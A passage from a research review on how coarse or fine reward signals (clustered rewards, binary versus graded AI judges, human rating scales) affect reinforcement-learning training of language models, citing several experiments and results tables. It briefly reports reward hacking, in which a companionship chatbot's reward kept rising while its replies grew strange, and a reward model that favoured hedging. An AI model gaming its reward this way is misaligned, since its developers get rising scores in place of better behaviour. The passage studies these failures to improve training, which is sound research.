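| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

The fall from 51.6 to 33.4 does not count as significant because the clustered runs had a standard deviation of 28.3. Those figures fit two runs at about 50 and one at about 1. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that the failed model answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question, and that the same failure affects training on raw rewards. The raw ArmoRM results support this, since their average of 19.1 and standard deviation of 27.0 fit two failed runs and one at about 50.

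The failure may therefore have little to do with discretization, but three runs are too few to tell. The significance test is also poorly suited to collapses, because one collapse makes the standard deviation so large that even an 18-point drop isn't counted as significant. Even without the failed run, clustering didn't help Skywork V2 on MATH. The other two clustered runs with the strong penalty scored slightly lower on average than the runs with raw rewards, and with the weak penalty clustering lowered the score by 2.3 points.

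With GRM, a stronger penalty solved much of the same problem. It raised the raw score by 9.0 points, compared with 6.4 for clustering under the weak penalty, and adding clustering to the stronger penalty gained only another 0.5. The stronger penalty did not solve the problem with ArmoRM, where clustering made a large difference under both penalties. Clustering seems most useful when the reward model is weak. It slowed training by about 15%.

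All three benchmarks have answers that a program can mark right or wrong, which suits a method that assumes distinct classes of quality. Results on these benchmarks don't show whether clustering preserves the difference between a good explanation and an excellent one.

### When the differences are real

Finer rewards train better policies when every difference in reward reflects a real difference in quality. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which models drew boxes around objects in photos. One model was rewarded according to its box's exact overlap with the correct box, and others only for exceeding an overlap of 0.5 or 0.75. All of them succeeded about 78% of the time when an overlap of 0.5 was enough. At thresholds stricter than the ones they were trained on, the models with binary rewards fell behind, and giving them more attempts per photo during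 training didn't help. The training methods also differed between the two kinds of reward, but the difference in reward is a convincing explanation, since a binary reward can't distinguish an acceptable box from a nearly perfect one.

Clustering can also distort the size of real differences, because it replaces rewards with ranks. Suppose a good answer has a reward of 10, a clumsy one 8 and a dangerous one −20, and clustering keeps all three apart. GRPO normalizes the raw rewards to 0.78, 0.63 and −1.41, so training encourages the clumsy answer almost as much as the good one. It normalizes the ranks 2, 1 and 0 to 1.22, 0 and −1.22, as if the clumsy answer were halfway between good and dangerous. A width large enough to merge the good and clumsy answers would avoid this.

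Neither version preserves the magnitudes across prompts that Whitfill and Slocum consider essential. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives correcting a dose no more weight than correcting a spelling mistake. A developer who collects magnitudes to capture that difference in importance needs a training method that keeps them.

A compromise is to keep a middle grade. Cole (2026) points out in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* that doubling every score's distance from the pass mark on a criterion would change no pass or fail verdict. A third grade adds a second cutoff, which some of the scores would cross. In tests on math and science answers, all 14 such artificial changes were detectable with three grades but not with two, although the underlying statistical model didn't fit health answers.

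The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) merged its AI judge's three grades for research reports into two for training, because judges and human experts agreed less about "partially satisfied". The middle grade may well be both the most informative and the least reliable. Cole tests what the grades can reveal but doesn't test which ones train a better policy.

### From coarse judgements to behavior

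Experiments that do train policies give mixed results. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI judges checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or scoring it from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 scale led to the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. With the stronger of the two judges, it did so in 7 of 8, though most differences were small.

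The stronger judge's verdicts were less accurate on the finer scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policies improved because fewer answers tied. If all eight sampled answers to a prompt get the same reward, they give GRPO no training signal. Rewards in the true-or-false condition could also take more than two values, because each one combined verdicts on several criteria.

In *CoRPO* (2025), by contrast, replacing a scale from 0 to 10 with the four values −2, −1, 1 and 2 raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.37 to 0.56. The share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. The four-point scale also had no middle value, so the gain may have come from forcing a positive or negative verdict rather than from having fewer steps.

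Coarse rewards can also be exploited. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a chatbot for companionship, uses binary rewards and criticizes continuous ones as easy to exploit. But when its developers rewarded the chatbot for replies that an off-the-shelf AI judge labeled as human-written, the reward kept rising while the replies became strange, so they had to train their own judge.

The choice of scale may matter less when developers use scores only to select training examples. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges score 15,406 answers in five formats, then fine-tuned 66 models on the selected answers. Yes-or-no verdicts produced a tie for first place on 77% to 78% of prompts, so most selections were random picks among the approved answers. A scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. Models fine-tuned on selected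 answers were better than those fine-tuned on randomly chosen ones, but no format was detectably better than another.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with human raters, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot responses on five-point scales, converted the toxicity ratings to three or two levels, and trained seven language models on each version.

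| Toxicity ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five levels, every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Three levels | 0.225 |
| Two levels, neutral ratings dropped | 0.198 |
| Five levels, ratings averaged and rounded | 0.229 |
| Five levels, majority vote | 0.158 |

Five rating levels reduced toxicity 22% more than two, a statistically significant difference. However, the two-level version dropped all the neutral ratings, so it had less data. Like Kagrecha and colleagues, Ali and colleagues derived the coarser versions from the fine ratings instead of asking people again. Averaging the ratings worked much better than taking a majority vote, and this choice made a bigger difference than the number of levels. The advantage of averaging fits the earlier point that disagreement contains information that coarse ratings hide.

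### Coarse rewards are different from coarse labels

The case for discretizing rewards does not justify coarse rating scales, because the two methods group answers differently. Suppose four answers have latent qualities of 2.6, 3.4, 3.6 and 4.4. A rater who rounds to whole numbers gives them 3, 3, 4 and 4, which merges two answers 0.8 apart and separates two that are only 0.2 apart. Clustering accurate rewards with a width of 0.5 would merge only the middle two. Clustering places the cutoffs in the gaps between the rewards for each prompt, whereas a rating scale has the same cutoffs for every prompt, and its ratings also reflect each rater's habits. Ordinal regression learns its cutoffs from data but also applies the same ones to every prompt.

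Grouping after training is also reversible. A developer who chose too large a width can rerun the clustering, but can't recover distinctions that raters never recorded.

Coarse labels do not lead to coarse rewards either. The reward model that favored hedging was trained only on win/loss labels, the coarsest possible, yet its rewards were continuous and oversensitive. More detailed labels could have prevented this oversensitivity. If annotators had marked the equally correct pairs as ties, the model would have learned a reward gap near zero for them.

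Yes-or-no labels can also avoid the problem if the question is specific enough. *RLBFF* (2025) converts written human feedback into yes-or-no labels for named principles and uses them to train reward models and then a policy. A liking for hedging can influence the label less when the question is whether an answer meets one principle.

For ordinary comparisons, the near-ties that developers often discard may be the best remedy for oversensitivity. An easy way to test this would be to restore the HelpSteer3 pairs that averaged to zero, treat them as ties, and measure specificity.
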